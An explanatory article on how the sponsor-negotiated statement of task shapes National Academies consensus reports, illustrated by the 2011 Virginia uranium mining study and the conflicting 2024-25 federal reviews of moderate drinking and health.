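# How sponsor-written statements of task shape National Academies risk verdicts

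## What is a statement of task, and who writes it?

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private, nonprofit body that advises the federal government on scientific questions. Congress chartered their oldest part, the National Academy of Sciences, in 1863. An engineering academy followed in 1964 and the Institute of Medicine in 1970. The institute became the National Academy of Medicine in 2015. A fourth body, the National Research Council, carries out most of the advisory work, so many older reports carry its name or the Institute of Medicine's.

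The National Academies' best-known product is the consensus study. The Academies appoint a committee of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts, who read the published research, hear testimony and write a report. After peer review, the report becomes the position of the National Academies. The committee works from an agreed statement of task, also called the charge, rather than choosing its own question. *Our Study Process*, a public National Academies guide archived in 2016, says the statement "defines and bounds the scope of the study". The sponsor, meaning the agency, legislature, foundation or company that requests the study or pays for it, helps write the statement.

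The wording of a statement of task probably matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In a 2005 booklet for new committee members, reprinted in the National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, the Academies rank studies of risk among the most difficult they do, because agencies often want specific answers before the science is conclusive. Committees must then rely heavily on their members' experience and judgment, which the statement of task can limit. It can specify the comparator, which is the group, activity or baseline against which the committee measures a risk. It can set the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before the committee may state a conclusion. It can also leave out the question most readers want answered, as happened when a study of uranium mining in Virginia covered the hazards but not whether the state should lift its ban. A report's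 verdict is its conclusion about a risk, which may be that the evidence is insufficient.

Peter Blair, then head of the Research Council's engineering and physical sciences division, gave Congress an example of how much a study depends on the question it addresses (Blair (2006), in *Science and Technology Advice to Congress*). Legislators who wanted a study of the electric power system after a major blackout could ask how to make the grid more secure and reliable. Engineers would review the system and issue specific recommendations. Or legislators could ask what would follow from different futures for the industry, from a centrally controlled national grid to full deregulation. That study would involve economic and political trade-offs and need a different mix of people, and consensus recommendations would no longer be the main goal. Blair told the legislators that the Academies' process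 suited the engineering question but did not, at the time, accommodate the broader one.

### Who pays and who asks

Federal agencies are the main sponsors. The National Academy of Sciences, whose accounts also cover the Research Council, took in $200.6 million from government contracts and grants in 2023 and $59.2 million from private ones, according to its *Report of the Treasurer* (2024). The government share was about 77%. In its tax return for 2024, the Academy reported spending $191.8 million on work under US government contracts and grants and $100.1 million on projects that the government did not fund, which makes the federal share about 66%. But nearly half of the privately funded spending was grants that the Academy passed on to others. Without such grants on either side, the federal share was about 76%.

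Three quarters is therefore a fair figure for the work the Academies do themselves, but only a rough guide to consensus studies. This is because the contracts also pay for workshops and fellowship programs, and the Department of Transportation alone supplied 40% of the government money in 2023.

Federal work has since shrunk. Spending at the Research Council fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, and spending on its direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%, according to Clare Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026). The Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. In July 2026, after months of Republican complaints about the Academies' climate work, President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, which would cut them off from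 federal funding (Zhang, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, 2026). The dispute was still going on at the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and* (2026).

A study can begin in Congress, in an agency, at a foundation or inside the Academies. Congress can order one by statute, and by Blair's count about 25 of the roughly 200 reports a year began this way in 2006. An agency usually still pays for these studies, through a contract that often takes six to nine months to arrange after the law passes. The legislators who asked for the study and the agency that negotiates the details may want different things. Most other studies start with an agency contract and no statute. Foundations and other private donors pay for some.

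The Academies can also choose a question and pay for the study themselves, which is called a self-initiated study. The budget for these is small. The National Academy of Sciences' *Treasurer's Statement* for 2017 describes the yearly draw on the endowment as "a much smaller sum" than the income from sponsors. Blair named two reports that the Academies had financed from their endowment or from foundations, *Making the Nation Safer* (2002), on terrorism, and *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, on the American economy. Blair explained that the Academies use this money for topics they think are important and that the government may be unwilling or unable to fund.

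The Academies also propose some of the projects that government agencies pay for. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, has had a standing contract with the Academies since 1994 and adds each new project to it as a "task order". Of the 62 task orders active in fiscal year 2008, NIH had initiated 31, the Academies 24 (nearly four in ten), NIH together with its parent department four, and Congress three, according to NIH's *National Academies Contract Review Fiscal Year 2008*. These figures cover one agency in one year, and some of the orders paid for continuing support rather than a single study.

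In the same review, NIH's policy staff urged NIH offices to take more of the initiative by sending the Academies more "statements of work", which describe what an office wants done and sometimes exactly how. They reasoned that an unsolicited proposal is quick to accept but may serve the agency's needs less well than one that answers a carefully written request.

### From first talks to published report

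Drafting starts with discussions in which Academies staff and members of the volunteer boards that oversee each field work out the study's questions, length and price with the sponsor. Sponsors can be thorough in these discussions. At NIH, a "task leader" negotiated the scope and checked whether the cost was realistic, and a panel of NIH staff had to review any project above $500,000.

When the two sides broadly agree, the Academies' staff write a prospectus for the Governing Board Executive Committee, the internal body that approves, amends or rejects a proposed statement of task. The committee rules on the text before the sponsor receives a formal proposal, according to the National Academies' *Program Sponsors* page, archived in 2012. Its members consider whether the question is important and timely, whether enough science exists to support a study, who will read the report and what effect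 it will have, and whether the Academies are competent to take it on. The National Academies say this review often changes the proposed task, and that the committee occasionally turns a study down as inappropriately framed or outside the institution's purview. The review is a real check on a sponsor's wording, but its strength is hard to judge because the guide contains no count of rejections and no example of a charge before and after amendment.

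The next step is the contract, which federal agencies can sign without inviting rival bids because the Academies do not compete for federal work. Once the money arrives, the Academies use the statement of task to decide what expertise and perspectives the committee needs. Sponsors may suggest names but do not select members. Staff collect nominations widely, the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional slate, and the public can comment on it. The Academies normally exclude candidates with a financial interest that the study could directly affect, but they can accept candidates with strong opinions and try to balance those opinions across the committee.

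The statement of task is written before the committee is chosen, so its wording can affect the verdict both by setting the question and by helping determine who answers it. It is hard to change afterwards. A committee that finds its task inadequate can petition the Executive Committee to modify it, but the National Academies warned new members in 2005 that it examines such petitions carefully, because a committee well balanced for one task may be wrong for another.

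The committee then gathers evidence, mostly in open meetings, and deliberates in closed ones. Nobody from the sponsor may attend the closed sessions or see a draft. When all the members are satisfied with the text, it goes to report review, where outside experts send written comments. The committee does not learn the experts' names until publication. It has to answer their comments but need not agree with them, and one or two monitors judge whether the answers are adequate. The sponsor receives the report only after sign-off and has no opportunity to suggest changes.

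### Where the charge binds

The statement of task becomes binding when a report is reviewed. At the top of their current criteria, the National Academies tell reviewers that a manuscript should respond to every aspect of the statement of task but "not go beyond it or the committee's expertise". A committee that thinks part of its task is badly posed must still address that part. If the members come to believe that a related question matters more, a reviewer can object to any answer they give to it, however good their evidence. Reviewers are supposed to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report responds fully to its statement of task, not whether they agree with the findings.

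The older review guidelines that the National Academies printed with the 2005 booklet set further limits. A member who could not join the consensus could write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, but it had to stay within the study charge. Committees were generally to avoid recommending reorganisations or larger budgets for government agencies unless the charge specifically asked for such advice. A sponsor could therefore keep these recommendations out of a report by not asking for them. Today the National Academies warn that organisational, budgetary and statutory recommendations may need additional institutional review.

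None of this guarantees that a committee will stay within its charge. Many charges are broad enough for a committee to argue that a disputed passage is in scope, and the monitor may accept the argument. Outsiders rarely learn what happened, because drafts and review comments stay confidential even after publication. A reader of an oddly cautious report cannot tell whether a reviewer objected to a bolder sentence as out of scope or the committee never wrote one. Most of the usable evidence on the effect of wording therefore comes from comparing published charges with the resulting reports.

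### What sponsors do not control

The National Academies' standard reply to doubts about their independence is that sponsors have "no control over the conduct of a study" once the task and budget are settled. This fits the procedures for that period, since sponsors do not appoint committee members, join deliberations or edit drafts. But in the guide that contains this assurance, the Academies also explain that their staff first settle the wording of the task with the sponsor. An agency that wants to avoid an awkward answer therefore does not need to interfere later if the task leaves out the question.

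Academies staff and board members share the drafting with the sponsor, and the Executive Committee can refuse the result. Blair also argued that outside sponsorship helps keep the work relevant, and that having many different sponsors helps keep it independent. These are reasonable points in the Academies' favour, but staff are still negotiating with a customer whose payment the project needs, which may make them slow to press for a question the customer dislikes. The talks are private, so outsiders can seldom tell who proposed or struck out a given phrase.

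A sponsor can still influence the question after the contract is signed. The National Academies now state that they will consider changing the scope of a project already under way, but that any substantive change needs "the concurrence of all project sponsors", so in effect each sponsor can veto a new question. NIH had a similar arrangement in 2008, when its contract officer could grant or deny changes to a task order. Its policy office wrote that it "steers the Academies' work and reports to better serve the NIH mission". The office may have exaggerated its own importance, and nothing in the review suggests that NIH altered a finding. A sponsor can also end a study by cancelling the contract, as federal agencies did repeatedly in 2025.

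### Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Federal law makes much the same distinction. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires panels that advise the government to open their proceedings to the public. In the 1990s, animal rights activists sued to have the Act applied to a committee of the Academies, and in 1997 they won in a federal appeals court. Benowitz, in *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building*, reported at the time that the case might force the Academy to open its advisory committees to public scrutiny. Late that year, Congress amended the Act through Public Law 105-153, which added Section 15.

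Section 15 exempts the Academies' committees from the Act's general rules, under which agencies manage the panels that advise them, and lets the committees continue to deliberate in private. In return, an agency may use a committee's advice only if no agency or federal official managed or controlled that committee. The Academies must also give the public notice of proposed members and a chance to comment, and must exclude people with conflicts of interest or disclose the conflicts they cannot avoid. They must hold information-gathering meetings in the open, post summaries of closed meetings and name the reviewers.

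All of these conditions concern the committee and its conduct. Section 15 has no rule about who frames the question or how much of the statement of task an agency may write. On a plain reading, an agency could draft all of it, obtain the Academies' approval, and lawfully use the resulting report, provided it did not interfere while the committee worked. Even the requirement of a balanced membership depends on the statement of task, since the law calls for balance appropriate to the committee's functions, and the statement of task defines those functions.

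Debate about the reform ran along the same lines. In *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Frederick Anderson, a lawyer with 30 years' service on Academies panels, complained that meetings had come to resemble public hearings and that the paperwork and exposure were putting good scientists off. Anderson admitted that this was an impression and that no survey supported it. Most of the essay's remedies dealt with who sits on a panel and how many of its sessions are open. It came closest to addressing the statement of task when it urged panel organisers to resist taking on "policy-laden topics".

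### The current principles and practices

The National Academies now publish "principles and practices", an undated list of what they will and will not do. They expect their federal portfolio to follow changing federal priorities, as it has under every administration, and they want each project to have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. They also list work and sponsors they will refuse. The rules there on advocacy, value judgments and thin evidence would bear on any study of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Other commitments cover the range of perspectives among members, speakers and reviewers, and the public's chance to contribute.

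The remaining promises protect the published record. The Academies will not withdraw a report that has passed review. They also will not revise it, even if the science changes, except to make minor factual corrections soon after release. They may examine the topic again when new evidence appears. A report on a narrow question therefore stays in circulation as written, and anyone who wants the broader question answered needs a new study, with a new statement of task and someone to pay for it.

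## Can a committee study a ban without saying whether to lift it?

In 1978 geologists found a rich uranium deposit at Coles Hill, in rural Pittsylvania County, in southern Virginia. In 1982 the state banned uranium mining until it had written regulations for it. The law named a condition for ending the ban, as some proposals to ban superintelligence do. In 1984 four state bodies concluded that the legislature should lift the ban if the state adopted a task force's recommendations on permits and regulation, according to the campaign blog Virginia Against Uranium (2012). But the price of uranium fell, and the company that had leased the deposit gave up its plans.

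Uranium prices rose again after 2005, and in 2007 two families living on and near the deposit formed Virginia Uranium, Inc. to mine it. The next year a group of state senators proposed a commission to assess the risks and benefits of mining. Their bill, which The Alliance (2008) reprinted, would also have let the commission recommend legislation. It died in the House of Delegates that March (LegiScan, *VA SB525*, 2008). In November the legislature's Coal and Energy Commission, whose duties include encouraging new energy sources, took up the question and created a subcommittee to oversee a study by the National Academies.

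### Two versions of the charge

Michael Karmis, a professor of mining engineering at Virginia Tech, developed the study's scope for the subcommittee and discussed it with the National Research Council. The subcommittee posted the draft online in early May 2009 and met in Richmond on 21 May to amend it in front of about 100 people, most of whom opposed mining. The draft, the National Research Council's *Uranium Mining in Virginia*, listed 11 tasks, and the Council's adopted text listed 12.

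| | Draft, early May 2009 | Adopted text, 21 May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Examine uranium mining as it relates to Virginia | The same, to help Virginia determine whether mining can safeguard health and the environment |
| First task | Uranium market trends | Health and safety (seventh in the draft) |
| Experience elsewhere | Types of deposit worldwide and best practices | The same, plus the effects of mining at sites with similar geology, water, climate and population |
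| Advice on permitting mining | Excluded | Excluded |
| Assessment of specific sites | Excluded | Excluded |

Delegate Amundson proposed adding the purpose clause and moving health to first place, according to the Virginia Commission on Coal and Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2009). The clause repeats the failed 2008 bill almost word for word. The important difference is that the bill would have required its commission to advise *whether* Virginia could mine uranium while protecting its citizens and land, whereas under the charge the study was only to assist the state in determining this.

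Delegate Abbitt added the task on comparable sites, and Senator Wagner had it extended to cover any available ways to reduce the harm. The subcommittee accepted these changes unanimously. It rejected Abbitt's request for more detail on tailings, the radioactive waste left after processing. Karmis had explained that the Research Council already counted tailings as part of "reclamation", the cleanup of a mine. The amended charge passed 8 to 2, with Abbitt opposed, according to The News & Record's *Uranium Study Set* (2009).

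The changes had uneven effects on the final report, which is organised by topic rather than by numbered task. Markets appear in chapter 3 and health in chapter 5, despite the effort to put health first. The report also covers tailings at length, although Abbitt had lost that vote. The task on comparable sites probably mattered more. The committee found that almost all US uranium mining had taken place in dry regions and that federal agencies had little experience of regulating it in wet ones. Opponents later relied heavily on this point.

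### Who wanted the bar?

Nobody at the May meeting moved to strike the sentence stating that the study "will not make recommendations about whether or not uranium mining should be permitted". The most likely source of that sentence is the Research Council. In March, Karmis had shown the subcommittee an outline whose tenth and last heading was "Findings and Recommendations" (Karmis 2009, *Uranium Mining in Virginia*). Karmis also wrote that the scope should be broad enough for the experts to "provide appropriate recommendations". The subcommittee adopted the outline as a working document, and Karmis went on to formal talks with the Research Council. The draft from those talks ruled out recommendations on whether to permit mining. When presenting it in May, Karmis told legislators that the Research Council's role was to collect and analyse information, and that the study would offer "advice,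 but not recommendations".

This evidence is circumstantial. Karmis may have meant only technical recommendations in March. The Virginia Commission on Coal and Energy's minutes of that meeting, also titled *Meeting Summary* (2009), list only the first nine headings. No document in the public file identifies who wrote the sentence.

Legislators also had reason to accept the bar, because it left the decision with them. At the May meeting Delegate Daniel Marshall, speaking as a member of the public, asked who would be competent to make a recommendation if the Research Council would not. Senator John Watkins replied that the full legislature would ultimately answer the policy question. Several speakers complained that the study would review information without reaching conclusions. Nothing in the record suggests that Virginia Uranium asked for the bar, and the subcommittee had not yet settled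 who would pay for the study when it adopted the text.

The rule against assessing specific sites seems to have come from Virginia. In March, before the formal talks, Karmis proposed two studies. The Academies would examine technical and health questions for the whole state, while another organisation would look at social, economic and environmental effects in particular places.

Virginia's politicians continued to describe a more ambitious study than the one in the charge. In August 2009, Delegate Kilgore, who chaired the Coal and Energy Commission, formally asked the Research Council to study whether uranium "can be mined and milled safely" in the state (Kilgore, 2009). In his letter of support, Governor Kaine referred to assessing both risks and benefits in Pittsylvania County. But the charge enclosed with Kilgore's request contained no task on benefits and ruled out an assessment of the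 Pittsylvania site. In this case, the sponsor appears to have wanted an answer at least as broad as the Academies were willing to give.

### The company's money

The legislative commission requested the study, and the subcommittee invited donations from anyone to fund it. Virginia Uranium agreed to pay the whole cost, about $1.4 million. Opposition groups declined to contribute, according to *Time to Allow Uranium Mining in Virginia* (Spencer and Tubb, 2012), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation. The company paid the money to Karmis's research centre at Virginia Tech, a public university, and the university signed the contract with the Academies.

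The Governing Board Executive Committee approved the proposal in November 2009 on conditions, which the National Research Council (2009) set out in a letter to Karmis. The Coal and Energy Commission would count as the sponsor, and only Virginia Tech and the Research Council would be parties to the contract, which had to protect the study's independence. The committee also objected to the company's plan to fund the work in increments, and wanted Virginia Tech to guarantee the full budget whatever the source. This was a sensible demand, because a company that pays in instalments can stop when it dislikes the direction of a study.

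The last condition concerned the charge. Task 12 asked for a sketch of a public education program for a uranium mine. Abbitt had objected in May that this assumed the safety questions would have reassuring answers, but the subcommittee kept it. The Executive Committee wanted the task dropped or replaced with a plain-language summary of the report. This is a rare published example of the Executive Committee changing a charge. The change removed a task that presupposed a mine but kept the two bars. In December the subcommittee's chairman read the bars out to the full commission, and the subcommittee's members unanimously accepted the revised text, according to the Virginia Commission on Coal and Energy's *Summary* (2009).

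Critics still called the study tainted. The National Academies' *Uranium Mining in Virginia* project page now lists Virginia Uranium as a sponsor beside Virginia Tech, a more candid account than the 2009 arrangement. It also discloses that one committee member, Henry Schnell, worked for AREVA, a company with uranium mining interests. The Academies said they could find nobody with equivalent expertise who didn't have a similar conflict. But if the money was meant to buy a friendly report, it failed. Many in Richmond had expected conclusions that would help lawmakers lift the ban, but Kumar (2011) reported in *The Washington Post* that the conclusions were more cautionary.

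### "Steep hurdles"

The 14-member committee met seven times over 11 months, visited two uranium mines in Saskatchewan, Canada, and released its findings on 19 December 2011. The National Research Council's *Uranium Mining in Virginia* (2012) concluded that if Virginia lifted the ban, there would be "steep hurdles to be surmounted" before mining could take place under rules that adequately protected workers, the public and the environment. Virginia had no experience regulating uranium mines, and existing laws had gaps, some caused by the ban.

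The committee gave specific reasons. Long exposure to the decay products of radon, a radioactive gas, causes lung cancer in uranium miners. A federal research institute had recommended a much lower exposure limit in 1987, but regulators had never made it binding. Tailings remain radioactive for thousands of years, and few data existed on how well modern storage would hold up over the long term. If a hurricane, earthquake or heavy rain caused the facilities to fail, contaminants could escape.

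The report also offered some reassurance, saying that modern international practice should "substantially" reduce environmental harm in the near to medium term. The committee thought such practice could give Virginia a starting point. It described rigorous use of these methods as necessary if the state went ahead, but did not say they would be sufficient.

According to the Academies' National Research Council page for the report, the committee was not asked to recommend whether Virginia should permit mining, consider the benefits, or compare the risks with those of mining other fuels such as coal. A fourth limit, which drew less attention, came from the charge's reference to mining as it related to "the Commonwealth of Virginia", which the committee read strictly. In its introduction, the committee acknowledged that effects would inevitably cross state borders, but said it had neither considered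 them explicitly nor sought the views of people in neighbouring states. Several speakers at the May 2009 meeting had stressed that Lake Gaston supplied water to North Carolina as well as to Virginian cities, but the minutes show no attempt to amend the phrase.

None of these limits barred the committee from stating whether uranium could be mined safely. A finding about safety is different from advice about a permit, and Amundson's purpose clause practically called for a safety finding. The verdict partly answers the safety question, since it implies that Virginia's rules at the time were not good enough, but it leaves open whether the state could ever overcome the hurdles.

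### Both sides claim the report

The Washington Times (2011) reported that on the day the study was released, Patrick Wales, Virginia Uranium's project manager, called it a "clear road map" for a safe mine. The director of the Roanoke River Basin Association, an opponent, expected the state to keep the ban because the study had not shown "beyond a reasonable doubt" that mining posed no threat, a standard that was not in the committee's charge.

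The Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAS Report Validates Major Environmental, Health Concerns Raised by Uranium Mining Opponents* reprinted passages on storms, tailings and weak regulation under its own headings, such as "A high stakes gamble". The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Uranium Mining* went further, telling supporters that the study had "confirmed" an "unprecedented risk". The committee's summary contains no such finding. A month after the release, Wales overstated the findings in the other direction, telling The Washington Times (2012) that every independent study for the state in 30 years had found that uranium mining could be safe under strict standards. The Academies' committee had called strict standards necessary, which is a weaker claim.

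Spencer and Tubb blamed the charge, arguing that a study which could not discuss benefits, other kinds of mining or conditions at Coles Hill was "necessarily a negative report", and that its lack of context left it open to manipulation by opponents. They wanted the ban lifted, but their complaint is partly fair. A committee asked mainly about hazards will mainly list hazards, and readers cannot tell whether the list is longer than the one for a coal mine. The committee did note that many technical aspects of the work would be essentially the same as in other hard-rock mining, with radiation as an added risk, but it did not quantify the difference.

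The complaint about benefits is weaker, because the same legislative commission had ordered a separate socioeconomic study from a consulting firm, Chmura Economics & Analytics. That study appeared three weeks before the Academies' report. Spencer and Tubb themselves report that Chmura projected 1,052 jobs a year over 35 years of operation and a net benefit to Virginia of almost $5 billion, with costs exceeding benefits only in the worst case. Legislators therefore had evidence on both risks and benefits before they had to decide.

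### The ban stays

In January 2012 Governor Bob McDonnell asked the legislature to leave the ban in place for that year's session. In a statement printed in the Augusta Free Press' *McDonnell* article, he called the Academies' study "broadly helpful" but complained that it had left many questions unanswered, some of which only an evaluation of Coles Hill itself could settle. He also said the study had improved understanding of the economic benefits, which it had not been asked to examine. McDonnell told state agencies to form a working group, draft regulations and report back within a year.

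He gave reporters another reason for the missing verdict. The committee could not judge whether mining would be safe, he said, because Virginia had no regulations to evaluate, a problem he called "a chicken-and-the-egg thing". This is a reasonable inference from the report. If it is right, the committee would have struggled to give a firm answer on safety whatever its charge, though it might still have been able to specify adequate rules.

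Senator Watkins then introduced a bill to let the state issue mining permits. He withdrew it on 31 January 2013, when it looked certain to fail, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2013) and Occupational Health & Safety's *Virginia Uranium Mining Ban Remains in Place* (2013). In August 2015 Virginia Uranium sued, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act overrode the state's ban. It lost in the district court, the court of appeals and finally the Supreme Court, which ruled against it 6 to 3 in June 2019, as SCOTUSblog's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) records. The ruling left the ban in force, but the courts were not asked to decide whether the mine would be safe.

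### Would the committee have agreed on an answer?

After the contract ended, some members who had read the same evidence and signed the same report gave conflicting opinions of their own. In August 2012 Peter deFur, who ran an environmental consulting firm near Richmond, opposed mining and called the obstacles "insurmountable". He argued that neither the state nor the federal government had any experience of uranium mining and processing in a rainy climate east of the Mississippi. A month later another member, an engineer from Colorado, wrote in the Richmond Times-Dispatch (2012) that the press and mining opponents had mischaracterised the report, and that Virginians "should be reassured that it can be done safely".

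Paul Locke, who had chaired the committee, kept his own view private. He told the Associated Press that the members came from mining, public health and environmental backgrounds and would probably disagree on whether to allow mining (AP's *NAS uranium study leader following Va. study*). He also described the study as "a 50,000-foot look" that was never meant to be the final word.

If Locke was right, the bar on recommending whether to lift the ban changed the verdict less than it might seem. Without it, the committee would probably have split, with at least one member dissenting, or settled on a conditional sentence much like the one about steep hurdles. Because of the bar, members didn't have to argue over the ban, and perhaps they agreed more easily on strong language about tailings and regulation. But the bar also kept legislators from learning how much the experts disagreed about what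 the evidence meant for the ban until after the governor had acted. Legislators might have learned more from an open split than from a text that each side could quote in its favor.

The exclusion of specific sites probably did more harm. The committee found that Coles Hill was the only deposit in Virginia that looked economically viable, and that a mine's effects would depend on conditions at the site. The statewide study therefore had to stay general about the only place where anyone wanted to mine. McDonnell cited this gap when he postponed a decision. State officials were then to examine Coles Hill and advise on whether to lift the ban, a question the Academies' charge had excluded.

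## Can two charges draw two verdicts from the same evidence?

Virginia commissioned only one study of uranium and health, so nobody can know what a different charge would have produced. Alcohol allows a closer comparison because two expert groups published reviews of how drinking affects health, one in December 2024 and the other in January 2025. Both groups were writing for the same edition of government advice, and they seemed to disagree about moderate drinking.

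The advice is the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revise every five years. The 2020–2025 edition advised men who drink to have no more than two drinks a day and women no more than one. A US standard drink contains 14 grams of alcohol, about as much as a 12-ounce beer. The advisers behind that edition had reviewed only one question about alcohol, its relation to overall death rates. Seven other questions about alcohol had not been reviewed since 2010.

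### Who asked, and who paid

Congress ordered the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) in an appropriations act of December 2022 and gave USDA $1.3 million for it. The charge, posted on the National Academies' project page, lists eight questions that USDA and HHS had already published. Five concern weight, certain cancers, cardiovascular disease, cognitive health and all-cause mortality. The other three concern drinking while breastfeeding. The committee had to grade the strength of the evidence but could not give "dietary guidance statements, recommendations, or advice".

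Congress had asked for more than the charge included. The act, which the House Oversight Committee later quoted, covered the eight questions "and other relevant topics" and referred to the study's "findings and recommendations". The charge the Academies adopted included neither the extra topics nor recommendations, and the project page gives no reason. In 2024 Congress still told the two departments to consider the Academies' "findings and recommendations", much as Virginia's politicians kept describing the uranium study as broader than its charge.

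The other review started earlier. In February 2022, officials from USDA and HHS's health office asked the federal Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Prevention of Underage Drinking (ICCPUD) to study alcohol and health for the guidelines, according to SAMHSA's *ICCPUD's Study on Alcohol Intake and Health*. SAMHSA, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, is the HHS agency that oversaw the work. ICCPUD agreed in April 2022, eight months before Congress acted. USDA had therefore helped request this study before it sponsored the other one.

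Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Research Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease* reports that SAMHSA and a contractor, Synergy Enterprises, funded the ICCPUD study. Six outside scientists carried it out. Their remit covered long-term drinking and disease, drinking and injury, the lifetime risk of illness and death "attributable" to alcohol, and alcohol's total burden on the country. Their draft also made no recommendations about how much to drink, according to *HHS Committee Publishes Findings on Alcohol and Health*, a notice from HHS's disease prevention office (ODPHP). The ban on advice in the Academies' charge therefore cannot explain why the findings differed.

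### What each group found

The Academies' committee pooled eight studies and found that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk of death from any cause than people who had never drunk (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.87). "Moderate" meant anything up to the existing limits of two drinks a day for men and one for women. The committee also reported a 10% higher risk of breast cancer and an 11% lower risk of stroke. It had moderate certainty in the mortality and breast cancer conclusions, meaning that new studies could change them. Within the moderate range, people who drank more died at about the same rate as people who drank less.

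The ICCPUD panel asked how many people per 1,000 would eventually die from alcohol at each level of drinking. *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study for Public Comment* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025) puts this lifetime risk at 1 in 1,000 for people who have more than seven drinks a week and 1 in 100 for those who have more than nine. It also states that the risk of dying from alcohol begins at low levels of average use. Its detailed estimates are less stark. In the table, a negative number means fewer deaths than among lifetime abstainers, and the brackets give the 95% interval.

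| Drinks a week | Men, deaths per 1,000 | Women, deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.3 (−46.6 to 11.4) | −14.8 (−34.0 to 5.6) |
| 3 | −10.6 (−40.9 to 16.4) | −10.9 (−30.3 to 10.6) |
| 7 | 1.7 (−28.8 to 29.1) | 0.2 (−19.4 to 21.9) |
| 14 | 39.3 (9.7 to 69.6) | 40.5 (18.5 to 63.3) |

At up to one drink a day, every interval includes zero. The best estimates for very light drinkers are in the same direction as the Academies' result but are too uncertain to show a benefit. The panel bases its warning about low levels of drinking mainly on particular diseases and on younger people. Several cancers and injuries became more likely from the first weekly drink, and the risk of an alcohol-related death before age 70 passed 1 in 1,000 at about three drinks a week.

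For people who have up to one drink a day, the Academies reported a lower death rate and the ICCPUD panel found no clear net effect. The two conflict more sharply over men who have between one and two drinks a day. The Academies saw no difference between the upper and lower parts of the moderate range, while the panel's estimate for men rose from about 2 deaths per 1,000 to 39. Part of that jump probably comes from Shield and colleagues' use of steps instead of smooth curves to model some diseases. In their model, the risk of ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, goes from 8% below the abstainers' level at one drink a day to 8% above it at two.

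### Abstainer bias

The choice of comparison group can reverse a result about moderate drinking. Many people who don't drink used to, and some of them stopped because they were ill. If researchers count these former drinkers as non-drinkers, moderate drinkers look healthier by comparison, which is called abstainer bias. The invented figures below show how it works.

| Group | People | Deaths in ten years | Death rate |
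|---|---|---|---|
| Never drank | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Former drinkers | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All non-drinkers | 1,500 | 200 | 13.3% |
| Moderate drinkers | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The moderate drinkers have a 10% higher risk than people who never drank (relative risk 11 ÷ 10 = 1.10). When the comparison group is all non-drinkers, the same drinkers have a risk about 17% lower (11 ÷ 13.3 = 0.83).

Both groups knew about this problem and both used lifetime abstainers as a comparator, so that choice does not explain why their verdicts differed. The Academies' committee applied it more strictly, excluding any study that mixed never-drinkers with former drinkers, even several that were otherwise relevant. The ICCPUD panel relied on published reviews and acknowledged that many supposed never-drinkers in the underlying studies had in fact quit drinking. Oddly, the National Academies list never-drinkers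 as the committee's secondary comparator. The primary one was other current drinkers, and that comparison produced the less quotable finding that drinking more or less within the moderate range made little difference.

Never-drinkers are an imperfect baseline too. Dai, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Health effects associated with alcohol consumption* that some of them avoid alcohol because of a long-standing illness. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 never-drinkers in the invented example had been ill since youth, and that 40 of them died. The other 800 would have had 60 deaths, a rate of 7.5%, and the moderate drinkers' 11% would be 47% higher. So removing former drinkers can still leave some bias in the same direction. The Academies' committee did warn of confounding in its mortality studies, meaning that other differences between drinkers and abstainers might account for the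 result.

### Charge, sponsor and committee

Most importantly, each charge determined which deaths to count. The Academies' committee had to answer a question about all-cause mortality, while the ICCPUD panel had to estimate deaths attributable to alcohol.

The ICCPUD panel listed the diseases and injuries that alcohol is known to cause. It searched 7,294 publications, kept 56 systematic reviews, and asked specialists to choose the best estimate of risk for each disease. It then applied those estimates to US death records and added up the results, including the few diseases for which light drinking seemed protective. All-cause studies also count deaths unrelated to alcohol, which this method leaves out, so if moderate drinkers in those studies are richer or better fed than abstainers, some of that advantage can look like a benefit of drinking.

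Shield and colleagues called all-cause studies "problematic" for this reason, and also because people who enrol in long-running health studies tend to be more middle-class than the population. These are strong objections, but the cause-by-cause method also has weaknesses. It misses any condition not on the list, while an all-cause study at least counts every death. The panel left out depression and HIV because it found no suitable reviews. The cause-by-cause estimates also come mostly from observational studies, which can have the same confounding.

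The two groups excluded much of each other's evidence. For its mortality question, the Academies' committee rejected studies that reported only deaths from specific causes. It also rejected existing reviews, which were the panel's main material. The two verdicts therefore drew on the same field of research but largely on different studies.

The eight questions in the Academies' charge also left out liver disease and injuries, so these counted only as part of overall mortality. The ICCPUD panel estimated that one drink a day raises the risk of liver cirrhosis by 37% in men and more than doubles it in women.

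The sponsor narrowed the Academies' study further. The committee wrote that it concentrated on moderate drinking partly because of "the exclusion of binge drinking by the sponsor", and cited slides from one of its early meetings. The published charge does not mention binge drinking. If the committee's account is right, a sponsor can limit a study's scope after the charge is written without formally amending it, which is in tension with the Academies' assurance that sponsors do not control the conduct of a study.

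The exclusion matters because occasional binges can cancel the apparent benefit of light drinking. Shield and colleagues cite a review in which moderate drinkers who never binged had a 36% lower risk of ischaemic heart disease than lifetime abstainers, while people who drank the same average amount but sometimes binged had no clear reduction. The exclusion deprived readers of this qualification, though it probably did not change the 16% figure much, since the committee ruled out only studies made up entirely of problem drinkers.

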